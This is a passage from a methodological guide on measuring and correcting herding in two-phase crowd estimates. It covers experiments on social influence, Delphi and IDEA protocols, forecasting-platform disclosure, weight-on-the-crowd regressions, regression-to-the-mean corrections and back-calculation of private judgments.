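The full-view students started with an average error of 91.2 calories and reduced it to 76.2 after seeing the other estimates. The blindfolded students, who didn't know what the food was, had an error of 66.0. They weighted the six estimates fairly evenly, whereas the full-view students kept their original answer 52.5% of the time. Averaging two randomly chosen estimates would have given an error of 74.1, so the full-view students did about as well with six estimates as they would have done by averaging two.

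In the second experiment, 89 participants gave no first estimate. The full-view group saw the food's name and six other estimates together and gave a single answer. Its average error was 76.0, almost the same as in the first experiment, and the blindfold group's was 66.1. Apparently, knowing the food's name was enough for people to form an opinion and favour estimates close to it. This supports the two-phase design, because it suggests that skipping phase one would not make participants much more open to the crowd.

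In the third experiment, blindfolded participants first answered from five other estimates and then learned the food's name. They changed their answers about 80% of the time, but their error rose only slightly, from 63.9 to 66.2, and stayed below the full-view group's 78.2. Delaying their own opinions therefore helped even after they were free to use them.

A blindfold can't replace phase one, however, because blindfolded people add no knowledge of the food and someone else has to supply the estimates they combine. The plain average of the six estimates also had a smaller error than either group in the first experiment, at about 55. An organiser who holds the independent scores can calculate that average directly, so people's reluctance to revise their estimates harms their own answers more than the crowd estimate. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel note that it is reasonable for people to favour their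 own opinion when they know more than their advisers.

### Answering before or after seeing the crowd

Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, ran five studies comparing advice given before and after people make their own estimate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes one in which 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph. Half saw a suggested age, the median guess of a separate group, before they saw the photograph. The others guessed from the photograph first, then saw the suggestion and could revise. People who saw the suggestion first had less confidence in it and tended to settle on an answer slightly above or below it, which Rader and colleagues call the push-away effect.

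In another study, with 1,232 people, some of the suggestions were far too high or too low. Participants who saw a bad suggestion before guessing stayed too close to it, and those who saw a good one before guessing still moved away from it. Participants who guessed before seeing a suggestion were more accurate overall, although both groups did better than people who received no advice.

This seems to contradict the blindfold experiments, in which people did better when they saw others' estimates first. The results probably differ because the blindfolded participants had nothing on which to base their own estimates, whereas people who saw a suggested age and then a photograph could still form an opinion, with the suggestion already in mind. Members of a scores-first group know the question, so they are more like the people in the photograph study. Their answers are useful for comparison, but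 an organiser shouldn't expect them to be better than revised scores.

### Reputation and the reluctance to revise

People may also stand by a first answer because changing it could make them look incompetent. Lukyanov (2026), in *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, models two experts who each forecast a yes-or-no event, receive more private evidence and then make a second forecast without being able to alter the first. Before the second forecast, a platform may show expert B expert A's first forecast. A decision maker eventually sees all the forecasts, and once the outcome is known, each expert earns a wage that depends on how able they look based on their record.

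In the equilibria that Lukyanov compares, able experts follow new evidence when it contradicts their first forecast, while less able ones may repeat themselves. Repeating the first forecast helps them if it turns out to be right, because a correct forecast followed by a wrong one looks worse than two correct ones. Suppose B's new evidence contradicts her first forecast, but she learns that A agreed with that forecast. She becomes more confident that it was right and may repeat it. If she does, the decision maker never learns about her new evidence.

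Lukyanov gives conditions under which the most accurate policy is to reveal some agreements and no disagreements. An expert who hears nothing can then infer that the other expert is more likely to have disagreed. Suppose that 60 of every 100 pairs of experts agree, and the platform reveals half of those agreements. B hears nothing in the remaining 70 pairs, and 40 of those pairs disagree. Silence raises the probability of disagreement from 40% to 57%, which may be enough to make a less able expert report the new evidence.

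In Lukyanov's illustration, the policy produces only about three more correct decisions per thousand than full disclosure. Withholding all feedback can be better when one kind of mistake is much more harmful than the other. The analysis assumes that experts give informative first forecasts, although the model has another equilibrium in which they ignore their evidence.

Selective silence would complicate a two-phase study, because the analyst would have to work out what each participant inferred from it. The model is more useful as a warning that participants may change their beliefs without changing their scores. If employers or clients will judge participants on their record, some may keep their original scores to protect their reputations. An organiser can weaken that motive by hiding participants' names from those employers and clients and rewarding the accuracy of the revised score.

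### What to disclose

The simplest display for measuring herding is a single figure with the number of scores it summarizes, because the analyst then knows what participants could move toward. The median is usually safer than the mean, as the absurd answers in Zurich showed. A range shows participants how much the crowd disagrees, but it draws attention to the two most extreme scores. Individual scores give participants the most information, but the analyst then has to guess how each participant combined them.

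A junior analyst who sees that the head of research gave a score of 120 may respond to that person's status rather than to the number. Hemming and colleagues asked participants to create code names and showed each group its members' estimates anonymously. Using the same code name in both phases hides participants' identities from each other but still lets whoever analyzes the data match each independent score to its revised score.

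Sharing reasons probably helped the groups in Buenos Aires, but if participants see scores and reasons together, the organiser can't tell which of them caused a revision. The organiser could instead disclose the scores, collect a revised score, then disclose the reasons and collect a third. An easier option is to show some groups only the scores and others both the scores and the reasons.

The organiser must also decide whether to show everyone's scores or a selection. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Crowd control*, studied that choice with 216 students in 18 groups of 12. The students answered 36 questions about large quantities, saw between one and eleven other group members' estimates, and answered again. They knew how many estimates they would see but not that the experimenters were choosing them in three different ways:

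- In the Random treatment, the estimates came from randomly chosen group members.
- In the Median treatment, they were the estimates closest to the group's median on a logarithmic scale.
- In the Shifted-Median treatment, they were the estimates closest to a target above the median.

The higher target was meant to correct for people's known tendency to underestimate large quantities. On 98 questions from an earlier study, the logarithm of the median estimate was about 0.9 times the logarithm of the true value. Dividing the logarithm of a new group's median by 0.9 therefore gives a rough estimate of the true value's logarithm. If the median is 10,000, its base-10 logarithm is 4, and 4/0.9 is about 4.44, which corresponds to a target of about 28,000. Calculating the target requires earlier questions of the same kind with known answers, but not the answer to the new question.

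Individual accuracy improved under all three treatments, slightly more when the experimenters selected the estimates than when they chose them at random. The crowd's median improved only mildly in the Random and Median treatments. It improved substantially more in the Shifted-Median treatment than in the Random one, because students moved partway toward estimates above their group's centre.

An organiser can also improve the crowd estimate without influencing anyone. When Jayles and colleagues divided the logarithm of every first estimate by 0.9, the crowd estimate improved about as much as it did with the Shifted-Median display, but individual answers became less accurate. The display made them more accurate, so choosing which scores to show is most useful when participants will act on their own revised scores. It also raises a question of honesty, because participants may mistake hand-picked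 scores for a fair sample.

Selecting which estimates to show also changes how strongly people respond to them. The students gave more weight to other people's estimates when those estimates were close together, as the ones nearest the median naturally are. In the earnings example, all five independent scores span 80 cents, but the middle three span only 35. Participants who saw just those three would think the crowd agreed more than it did, and might follow it more closely. Students also gave more weight to estimates above their own than to those below. The measured weight that people give the crowd therefore depends on the display and the kind of question as well as on the participants.

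### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is an established procedure of this type. Participants answer anonymously over several rounds, a coordinator gives them a statistical summary of the answers after each round, and the group's final answer is also a statistic, such as the median. Dalkey reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that a wide initial spread usually shrinks with every round, mostly between the first and the second, so two phases should capture most of the convergence that a longer Delphi exercise would produce. Where RAND could check the answers, accuracy also increased over the rounds.

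However, accuracy does not always increase. Girard and colleagues ran a stripped-down Delphi in which students saw only how many of their contacts had chosen each option. They define a question's "trickiness" as the share of people who get it wrong in the first round instead of admitting that they are unsure. On tricky questions, social influence made the problem of confident wrong answers worse.

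Girard and colleagues had recorded first answers, so they could also see who learned. Students who began with the right answer were correct about 90% of the time in later rounds. By the tenth round, about half of those who had started unsure had the right answer, compared with about a quarter of those who had started with the wrong one. Results from participants who saw nobody else's answers suggested that extra thinking time was unlikely to explain the improvement.

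The IDEA protocol keeps Delphi's private estimates and adds a discussion. In the reef study, 76 people had two weeks to give their first estimates. The facilitator then divided them at random into eight groups and sent each group a graph of its members' estimates. Over the next ten days, participants emailed comments and questions to the facilitator, who circulated them to the group each day. Participants then gave their second estimates privately, and the organisers averaged them without requiring agreement.

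Hemming and colleagues report that this process further improved individual and group judgements, though not on every question. They checked whether each change was large enough to matter, using thresholds based on the normal variation in each quantity. Hanea and colleagues found that second-round IDEA forecasts of geopolitical events did well against a simple average of forecasts and a prediction market.

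These results support using IDEA to get better estimates, but they are weaker evidence about herding. All eight reef groups received both feedback and discussion, so the change between rounds combines the effects of seeing other people's numbers, hearing their arguments, understanding the questions better and reconsidering the answer. To separate these effects, an organiser could run IDEA alongside a group that sees only the numbers and a control group with no disclosure.

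### When forecasting platforms reveal the crowd

Public platforms rarely have a fixed set of participants who can all answer at once. The online forecasting platform Metaculus handles this by hiding its Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. As of November 2026, nobody can see this figure "for a while" after a question opens, which prevents the very first forecasts from having too much influence. Users can also hide it in their settings.

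Metaculus's delay means early forecasters can't see the crowd forecast, but users who arrive after the delay can see it before making their first forecast. Estimize's experiment instead hid other forecasts from each user until that user had entered one. On Metaculus, only forecasts made during the delay are close to independent scores. An analyst could pair them with the same users' later forecasts, but would need to know when the delay ended and account for news that arrived between the two forecasts.

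Locking forecasts at a deadline provides independent scores only if the platform also hides the crowd forecast until then. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) announced that a snapshot of forecasts on January 17 would determine the contest rankings, while entrants could keep updating afterward. A snapshot like this preserves early forecasts for later comparison.

### Failures to check for

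| Failure | How it shows in the data | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Leak before phase one ends | Later independent scores bunch around earlier ones, or people who know each other give matching figures | Shorten phase one, record submission times and analyse suspect scores separately |
| Dropout between phases | People who leave had different independent scores or stated confidence from those who stay | Report the phase-one crowd estimate for everyone and for those who stayed |
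| Selective revision | Many changes are exactly zero, and people who revise started further from the crowd or were less sure | Include everyone who saw the scores, whether or not they moved |

Phase one may encourage leaks. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, argue that thinking independently about a decision makes people's own views come to mind more easily, so they are more likely to mention them when asking for advice. A participant who has worked out an answer may therefore pass it on to a colleague who hasn't answered yet. Later scores that bunch together don't prove a leak on their own, since a company announcement halfway through phase one would have the same effect.

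Dropout can look like herding. If the forecaster at 150 leaves after phase one, the mean falls from 105 to 93.75 and diversity falls from 780 to about 342, even though the other four keep their scores. In a similar example from Metaculus, forecasts of 80%, 60% and 20% have a median of 60%, and the Community Prediction becomes 50% when the person at 60% withdraws. In the reef study, 18 of the 76 participants left after the first round, and Hemming and colleagues excluded them from the group averages for both rounds. This makes the rounds comparable, but the averages describe only the people who stayed.

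Selective revision is normal, but it becomes a problem if the analyst compares people who revised their scores with people who didn't. Jayles and colleagues found that students who gave little weight to others' estimates started out more accurate and barely improved, while those who gave more weight started out less accurate and largely caught up. An analyst who looked only at the second group would overestimate how much people follow the crowd and how much they gain from it.

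## Estimate how far people moved toward the crowd

With an independent score and a revised score from each participant, an analyst can calculate the *weight on the crowd*, the fraction of the distance from a person's own score to the disclosed figure that the person moves:

weight on the crowd = (revised score − independent score) / (disclosed figure − independent score).

A weight of 0 means the person kept their score, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the disclosed figure. In the earnings example, where the company later reports 100, suppose all five forecasters see their mean of 105 and then revise as follows.

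| Independent score | Distance to 105 | Revised score | Change | Weight on the crowd | Squared error of revised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 35 | 84 | 14 | 0.4 | 256 |
| 85 | 20 | 93 | 8 | 0.4 | 49 |
| 100 | 5 | 102 | 2 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 120 | −15 | 114 | −6 | 0.4 | 196 |
| 150 | −45 | 132 | −18 | 0.4 | 1,024 |
| **Average: 105** | **0** | **105** | **0** | **0.4** | **305.8** |

The average squared individual error falls from 805 to 305.8 and diversity from 780 to 280.8, while the mean stays at 105.

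The displayed mean includes each person's own score, so in a group of five, a weight of 0.4 on the displayed mean equals a weight of 0.32 (four-fifths of 0.4) on the mean of the other four. In a crowd of 100, the difference is negligible.

When answers span orders of magnitude, calculating the weight from their logarithms is more sensible. Someone who moves from 10 to 100 after seeing 1,000 has covered 9% of the distance in ordinary units but half of it on a logarithmic scale. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* fits the weight on a logarithmic scale and finds a value of 0.53 across six estimation tasks.

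### Scores close to the disclosed figure

The ratio is unstable when a person's first score is close to the disclosed figure, because the denominator is small. Suppose the forecaster at 100 remembers a tax credit between the two phases and reports 110 instead of 102. Because the mean was only 5 cents away, the weight rises from 0.4 to 2, although the extra 8 cents had nothing to do with the crowd. The same 8 cents would raise the weight of the forecaster at 70 only to 0.63. If the first score is exactly 105, the ratio is undefined. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which uses the same measure for advice from AI systems, warns of this instability and notes that weights can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

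A single extreme ratio can distort an average. With the other four forecasters at 0.4, the tax credit raises the mean weight from 0.4 to 0.72. Many researchers therefore clip the ratio, a practice that *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) describes as typical. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, for example, values above 1 become 1 and negative values become 0. But clipping can make herding appear where there is none. Suppose disclosure has no effect, and random changes produce weights of −0.6 and 0.6 equally often. Clipping raises their average from 0 to 0.3.

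People also tend to keep their own figure when the disclosed one is close to it. In the first experiment in *Effects of distance*, 27 students estimated the distances between European capitals, then saw advice the experimenters had set between 5% and 75% above or below each estimate. When the advice was closest, students kept their own figure about 80% of the time. The average weight they gave the advice rose steeply as it moved further away, then slowly declined. A crowd that mostly agreed at the start may therefore show a low weight simply because few people saw a reason to move.

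It helps to report how many people moved as well as how far. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* proposes a two-stage model in which a person either responds to advice or doesn't, and those who respond then decide how much to use it. An average weight of 0.4 could mean that all five forecasters moved 40% of the way, or that two adopted the mean and three ignored it. If the two who adopted it were those at 70 and 85, the crowd estimate would rise from 105 to 116.

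### From ratios to a regression

To avoid dividing by small distances, an analyst can plot each person's change against their distance from the disclosed figure and fit a straight line. The slope estimates the weight people gave to the crowd. People who started far from the figure influence the slope most, and their movement is also the easiest to distinguish from a small unrelated change. In the tax-credit example, the slope is 0.41, while the average ratio is 0.72.

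Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, recommend regression for similar reasons. They accept that the ratio is intuitively simple but argue that it causes several measurement problems and limits researchers to one kind of experiment.

Da and Huang used a regression of this kind on Estimize, where users made a blind forecast and could revise it once the site restored the other forecasts. They assume that each forecast combines the user's private signal, y, with the Estimize consensus, c. If w_b is the weight on the private signal in the blind forecast and w_r is the weight on it in the revised forecast, then

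blind forecast = w_b × y + (1 − w_b) × c

revised forecast = w_r × y + (1 − w_r) × c.

Subtracting c from the blind forecast leaves w_b × (y − c). Subtracting the revised forecast from the blind one leaves (w_b − w_r) × (y − c). Nobody can observe y, but dividing the second result by the first removes it:

blind − revised = ((w_b − w_r) / w_b) × (blind − c).

Regressing the left side on (blind − c) therefore estimates the proportion by which users cut the weight on their private signal. Da and Huang found a slope of 0.523, or 0.534 after allowing for differences between industries, with a standard error of about 0.05. On average, users who changed their blind forecast moved it a little over halfway to the consensus.

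If the blind forecast is wholly private, w_b is 1, the slope equals 1 − w_r, and users gave about 53% of the weight to the consensus and 47% to their own signal. Da and Huang made this assumption in a December 2015 draft and concluded that users relied more on public information than on private. The published version allows w_b to be less than 1, which is more realistic because the blind page still showed the Wall Street consensus. If w_b were 0.8, a slope of 0.53 would make w_r about 0.38. The revised forecast would then give 62% of the weight to the consensus, including the 20% it had before disclosure. In both cases, users moved 53% of the distance from their blind forecast to the consensus.

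These figures come from the pilot experiment, in which half of the blind users revised within ten minutes. In a later round, revisions came two days after the blind forecast on average, so news could have caused some of them. The pilot is therefore a sensible choice, but the regression has only 104 observations, while the pilot's 13 earnings releases had 508 blind users between them. Da and Huang don't explain the difference when they describe the regression. If all 104 came from users who revised, the slope would overstate how far the whole crowd moved. A slope of 0.53 among revisers would be about 0.27 for everyone if half the users revised and both halves started equally far from the consensus.

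### A positive slope without any influence

A more basic problem with the regression is that the blind forecast appears on both sides, in the change and in the distance from the consensus. Any random error in it therefore pushes both quantities in the same direction.

Suppose four people all privately think a company will earn 100 cents, but each answer they give is randomly 10 cents too high or too low. They answer twice and never see anyone else's answers.

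| First score | Second score | First − second | First − 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 0 | −10 |
| 90 | 110 | −20 | −10 |
| 110 | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| 110 | 110 | 0 | 10 |

People who first answered 90 go up by 10 on average, and those who first answered 110 go down by 10. If an analyst uses 100 as the consensus, the slope of revision against initial distance from the consensus is 1, as if everybody had adopted the crowd's figure. Averaging each person's ratio of revision to distance doesn't solve the problem, since the ratios are 0, 2, 2 and 0, which also average 1.

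Real crowds have lasting differences of opinion as well as random variation, which makes the false slope smaller. If nobody influences anybody and the random errors in the two answers are unrelated, the slope equals the random share of the variance in first scores around the consensus, so it is 0.15 when 15% of that variance is random. This is an example of *regression toward the mean*, in which an unusually high or low first measurement tends to precede a more ordinary one.

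Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, demonstrated the effect by measuring conformity to ratings that nobody saw. Thirteen students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces from 1 to 8. After each rating, a computer generated a group rating within three points of the student's own. The students believed this rating was on the screen but invisible to them. When they rated the faces again 30 minutes later, the usual analysis showed that their ratings had moved significantly toward the group's. The computer could generate a group rating well above a student's only if the student's first rating was low, and low ratings tend to rise on a second attempt anyway.

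Yu and Chen suggest three remedies:

- Add the first rating to the regression as a second explanatory variable. In their data, this cut the apparent effect of the group rating from 0.082 to 0.005.
- Compare only items that had similar first ratings but different group ratings.
- Use a control group.

The first two methods don't work for a single question on which everyone sees the same mean. In the earnings example, a person's distance from the disclosed figure is always 105 minus their first score, so no regression can separate the effect of distance from the effect of the first score. Both methods need disclosed figures that vary among people with similar first scores, as they did in the face experiment. A control group works even when everyone sees the same figure.

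### Correcting the slope with a control group

Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, ran the face experiment with a control group. They asked 54 students at the University of Bonn to rate 180 faces twice on a six-point scale. Half the students saw an invented group rating after each first rating, and the control group saw none. In the control group, the rating of a face that a student had first scored one point above their own average fell by an average of 0.374 points the second time.

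They subtracted this expected change from every change in the group that saw ratings. If a student rated a face two points above their average and later lowered it by one point, the expected fall, based on the control group, was about 0.75, leaving 0.25 attributable to influence. They also calculated a conformity score for each student from the correlation between the group's deviation and the change in rating. The average score fell from 0.235 to 0.100 after the correction, so more than half of the apparent conformity was an artefact. The remaining conformity was still clearly above zero. Yu and Chen's experiment could not have detected it because it had no visible ratings.

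The same method works for the slope. The analyst runs the regression separately in each group, using for the control group the mean that its members would have seen. Suppose the slope is 0.40 with disclosure and 0.15 without. Then

0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25

is the part of the movement that disclosure caused, as a fraction of the original distance. The forecaster who started at 70 moved 14 cents of the 35 to the mean. The control group implies that someone starting there would have moved about 5.25 cents anyway, which leaves 8.75 cents for disclosure.

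Another reasonable calculation gives a slightly larger weight. Without disclosure, this forecaster would have reported about 75.25, which is 29.75 cents from the mean, and 8.75 is 29% of that distance. In general, the weight is 1 − (1 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.15), or 0.29. This calculation is better if people form a fresh opinion in phase two and then move part of the way from it to the crowd. Simple subtraction assumes instead that the two effects add up. Schnuerch and colleagues make the same assumption and acknowledge that it needs more testing.

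Correction also makes the estimate less precise, because both slopes are uncertain. If each has a standard error of 0.05 and the groups are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 0.07. The corrected weight of 0.25 then has a 95% interval from about 0.11 to 0.39. If the control group is very small, the organiser may be unable to tell whether herding was slight or substantial.

### The Estimize placebo test

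The Estimize experiments had no group that forecast twice without seeing the others' forecasts, but Da and Huang ran a placebo test. They repeated the regression with the Wall Street consensus in place of the Estimize one. Blind users could see the Wall Street figure from the start, so restoring the page gave them no new reason to move toward it. Da and Huang describe the coefficient as "small and insignificant" but don't give its value.

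This looks like good evidence against the artefact. The blind forecast is still on both sides of the placebo regression, so random variation should still produce a positive slope. But real movement toward the Estimize consensus should also produce a positive slope, because people who start above one consensus are usually above the other.

The test can't separate herding from random variation, as an example shows. Suppose blind forecasts have a variance of 100 around the Estimize consensus, and the gap between the two consensuses varies independently with a variance of 500. The blind forecasts then have a variance of 600 around the Wall Street figure. A slope of 0.53 in the main regression implies a covariance of 53 between the revision and the distance. In the placebo regression, the covariance is still 53 but the variance is six times larger, so the slope drops to 0.09, whether the covariance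 comes from herding or from random variation. If the two consensuses were almost the same, the slope would stay near 0.53 under both explanations.

The placebo result is evidence against users falling back on the Wall Street figure, since that would have produced a large coefficient. Only a control group could measure how much of the 0.53 would have appeared without disclosure. The amount may be small, because many users revised within minutes and had little time to form a new opinion.

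### Reasonable updating and excess herding

Even a perfectly measured weight doesn't show whether people followed the crowd too much. That depends on how good the crowd's information is compared with their own. Da and Huang use a standard Bayesian benchmark, meaning the forecast that someone would make by combining the available evidence according to the rules of probability. Suppose a private signal and the consensus each equal the truth plus an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. The *precision* of each is one divided by the variance of its error. The best weight on the private signal is then

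h = private precision / (private precision + consensus precision),

and the best weight on the consensus is 1 − h.

In the earnings example, suppose the forecasters' errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 30 cents. The error of the other four forecasters' mean then has a standard deviation of 15 cents, which gives that mean four times the precision of a single forecast. The best weight on the others' mean is therefore 0.8, which is the same as adopting the displayed mean of all five. The forecasters actually gave the others' mean a weight of 0.32. The table compares 0.32 with the best weight in four situations.

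| Situation | Error of own forecast | Error of others' mean | Best weight on others' mean | A weight of 0.32 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equally good, independent forecasters | 30 | 15 | 0.80 | Too low |
| The other four all repeat one source | 30 | 30 | 0.50 | Too low |
| The forecaster is a specialist | 10 | 15 | 0.31 | About right |
| The forecaster has almost certain knowledge | 5 | 15 | 0.10 | Too high |

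An analyst can also use an observed weight to estimate how precise people seem to think the others' mean is. According to *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, a weight of w implies a perceived precision of w/(1 − w) relative to one's own. A weight of 0.32 implies that people treated the others' mean as about half as precise as their own forecast. In the first row of the table, it is actually four times as precise.

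Once the outcomes are known, a regression can test whether a group put too much or too little weight on private signals. Let k be the weight people actually used. Their forecast differs from the best one by (k − h) × (y − c) and from the consensus by k × (y − c). The error of the best forecast is unrelated to (y − c), so a regression of forecast error on distance from the consensus has a slope of (k − h)/k, or 1 − h/k. A positive slope means that people relied too much on their own signals, and a negative slope means that they herded too much.

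In Estimize data from before the experiments, the slope was 0.424 for forecasts by users who had not opened the page of other forecasts and 0.150 for those who had. By this formula, users who hadn't looked put about 74% more weight on their private signals than they should have, and users who had looked put about 18% more. The second group followed the crowd more, but still less than would have been best for their own accuracy. Da and Huang still found that viewing other forecasts made the crowd estimate worse, so herding can harm a crowd's estimate even when no individual herds too much for their own accuracy.

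These percentages are probably somewhat too high. The forecast appears on both sides of this regression as well, so typing errors and hasty guesses push the slope up and look like excessive confidence in private information. Users also chose whether to open the page, and those with little information of their own may have been more likely to look.

The later experiments assigned access to the page at random, which removes the problem of choice and provides a check on the 0.53. The slope was 0.670 for blind forecasts and 0.113 lower for matched forecasts by users who could see the page. Under the formula, access reduced the weight on private signals by about a quarter, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about 40%. This is roughly half the reduction estimated by comparing blind and revised forecasts. Some users with access may not have studied the page, which would make the experimental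 estimate too small. Random variation, or a sample made up mainly of people who revised, would make the 0.53 too large. The true value may well lie between the two estimates.

De Martino, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues (2017), in *Social Information Is Integrated into Value and Confidence Judgments*, tested whether people adjust their weights in the direction the benchmark implies. Their analysis covers 18 people who rated 210 Amazon products and reported their confidence in each rating. The participants later rated the products again while seeing the real customer reviews, including the average rating and the number of reviewers. They moved further toward the average when they had been less confident at first and when the average came from more reviewers.

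This supports the view that much herding is a sensible response to evidence. But how much someone likes a pair of headphones has no correct answer, so the study can't show whether the weights were right. The second screen also left out the product descriptions participants had seen the first time, which could have made them rely more on the reviews.

### Testing and correcting a set of ratings

On a short rating scale, most people keep their rating or move it by one step, and a few move it by a lot, so a method that assumes normally distributed errors may mislead. A 2014 project on the California Report Card, an online rating system designed to encourage political engagement, addressed this problem with a procedure for 9,390 ratings. Users gave ratings before and after they saw the average.

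The researchers first tested whether the changes were consistent with social influence, using a new method built on the Wilcoxon statistic. This statistic uses the rank order of values, not their exact size, so one person who jumps from the bottom of the scale to the top can't determine the result. They found statistically significant evidence of influence.

They then fitted a polynomial regression to predict what the ratings would have been without the crowd's influence. This kind of model can follow a curve as well as a straight line, which is useful if, for example, people far from the average move proportionately less than people near it. They chose the curve's complexity using the Bayesian information criterion, which favours a close fit but penalises every extra term. The model predicted changed ratings with a normalised root-mean-square error of 12.8% and reduced the measured bias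 by 76.3%.

The 76.3% measures how well the model undoes the change between the two ratings. It equals the reduction in herding only if people would have given the same ratings twice without disclosure. Regression toward the mean also pulls second ratings toward the average, and a rank-based test does not prevent this. An organiser using the procedure should therefore run the same test and fit the same curve on a control group that rates twice without disclosure.

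### Differences between people

Some organisers want to know who follows the crowd, perhaps to find out whether specialists stick to their own scores. One question per person isn't enough to tell. Suppose people's true weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, and random changes add an error with a standard deviation of 0.4 to each measured weight. Only 6% of the variance in the measured weights then reflects real differences between people. Averaging over 16 questions would raise that to half.

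The correction for regression toward the mean also matters more for some people than for others. Someone who uses the whole rating scale has more extreme first ratings, and so more apparent conformity, than someone who gives every face a 3 or a 4. When Schnuerch and colleagues corrected each student's score, the range changed from 0.085–0.370 to −0.023–0.289. The corrected and uncorrected scores correlated at 0.80, so the correction changed some students' ranks. The correction used one average slope for everyone, which seems reasonable because slopes in the control group differed little from person to person.

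Mixed-effects regression, the method that Rebholz and colleagues propose, estimates all the weights together. Each weight is the sum of an overall average, an amount for the person, an amount for the question and the effects of any known characteristics. When a person has given few answers, the model pulls an extreme estimate of their weight toward the average, because it is more likely to be a fluke. In an application that Rebholz (2023) presented on a poster, experts gave significantly less weight to advice than laypeople did. Laypeople gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person, while experts treated the two alike. By the Bayesian benchmark, experts who know more than their advisers should give advice less weight, so a lower weight alone isn't evidence of stubbornness.

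### Movement toward high and low scores

A single slope also hides any difference between moving up and moving down. Jayles and colleagues found that people followed high scores more readily than low ones, and so did Muchnik.

Such an imbalance moves the crowd estimate even when everyone sees the correct mean at the same time. Suppose the forecasters at 70, 85 and 100 move halfway up to 105, while those at 120 and 150 move only 30% of the way down. The revised scores are 87.5, 95, 102.5, 115.5 and 136.5, with a mean of 107.4. The crowd's error therefore grows from 5 cents to 7.4 cents, although the average weight of 0.42 is almost the same as before.

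An analyst can detect this by fitting separate slopes for people who started below the disclosed figure and people who started above it, in both the disclosure group and the control group. The control group is necessary because random variation may not be symmetrical. For instance, earnings estimates that are far too high may include more typing errors than estimates that are slightly too low, and people who correct those errors will seem to follow the crowd downward.

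## Recover private scores when independent scores are missing or impure

Most platforms keep only the score a person entered after seeing other people's scores. If the platform also recorded what the person saw, an analyst who knows how much weight people usually give the crowd can estimate the person's private judgment from the score they entered.

### Working backward from a report

Let k be the weight that people give their own judgment, which is 1 minus the weight on the crowd. Then

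report = k × private judgment + (1 − k) × figure seen,

and rearranging gives

private judgment = (report − (1 − k) × figure seen) / k.

In the high-to-low sequence from the earnings example, the fifth forecaster saw a mean of 129.11 cents and reported 99.56. The true k was 0.5. Subtracting half of 129.11 from the report leaves about 35, and dividing that by 0.5 gives the private judgment of 70. An analyst who thought k was 0.7 would subtract only 38.73, divide the remaining 60.83 by 0.7 and get 86.9.

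The table repeats the calculation for all five forecasters under four values of k.

| Position | Figure seen | Report | If k = 0.3 | If k = 0.5 (true) | If k = 0.7 | If k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 135 | 100 | 120 | 128.6 | 135 |
| 3 | 142.5 | 121.3 | 71.7 | 100 | 112.1 | 121.3 |
| 4 | 135.4 | 110.2 | 51.4 | 85 | 99.4 | 110.2 |
| 5 | 129.1 | 99.6 | 30.6 | 70 | 86.9 | 99.6 |
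| **Mean** | | **123.2** | **80.7** | **105** | **115.4** | **123.2** |

Guessing k too high is safer than guessing it too low. Setting k to 0.7 gives a recovered mean of 115.4 and removes a little under half of the distortion. Setting k to 0.3 gives a mean of 80.7, which is further from 105 than the uncorrected 123.2.

A low k also magnifies random errors, because the formula divides the distance between the report and the figure the forecaster saw by k. If the forecaster mistypes the report by 2 cents, the recovered judgment is wrong by 4 cents when k is 0.5 and by 20 cents when k is 0.1.

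### Why reports alone cannot settle k

Every column in the table reproduces the five reports exactly. In the last column, nobody herded and the forecasters just disagreed. We can't tell which column is right from the reports and the figures the forecasters saw, because there are five reports and six unknowns (the five private judgments and k). Adding a sixth forecaster doesn't help, because it adds one more unknown along with one more report.

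The analyst therefore has to add something else, such as an assumption that people who arrive late hold the same private opinions, on average, as people who arrive early. In the table, that assumption would count against k = 1, under which every forecaster happens to be less optimistic than the one before. But the assumption would be wrong here, because the forecasters did arrive in order of optimism.

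A better option is to measure k by running the two-phase design, with a control group, on a random subsample of users, and then to apply that k to everyone else's reports. If the estimate of k is between 0.4 and 0.6, the fifth forecaster's private judgment is between 55 and 80 cents, a range too wide to be much use. But the mean of the five recovered judgments is between 96 and 111, and both ends of that range are closer to 105 than the uncorrected mean is.

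The subsample has to see the same kind of display as everyone else and answer the same kind of question, since both affect how far people move their answers. The subsample's estimate of k may be slightly too high if people cling to an answer they have already given, but that is safer than an estimate that is too low.

### When people don't share one k

The formula assumes that everyone is a compromiser. Das, Gollapudi and Munagala tested this assumption in *Modeling Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* with two Mechanical Turk surveys, each with about 200 participants. In one, people estimated the number of dots in three images, and in the other, monthly sales of two car models and two soft drinks. After each person answered, the researchers showed them between 5 and 20 made-up answers, presented as coming from earlier participants, and asked the question again. The made-up answers were either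 all above or all below the person's own.

People responded in three ways. Some kept their own answer, some compromised, and some switched to one of the answers shown, preferring one close to their own. The same person could respond differently depending on how many answers the survey showed and how those answers were distributed.

Suppose two forecasters both privately expect 110 cents and see a mean of 130. One keeps 110 and the other copies 130, so the average k is 0.5. Inverting each report with that k gives private scores of 90 and 130, both wrong. But inverting the average report of 120 gives (120 − 65)/0.5 = 110, which is correct. An average k can therefore recover a crowd's mean private judgment even when it can't recover individual ones, as long as the people who copy and the people who don't start with similar opinions.

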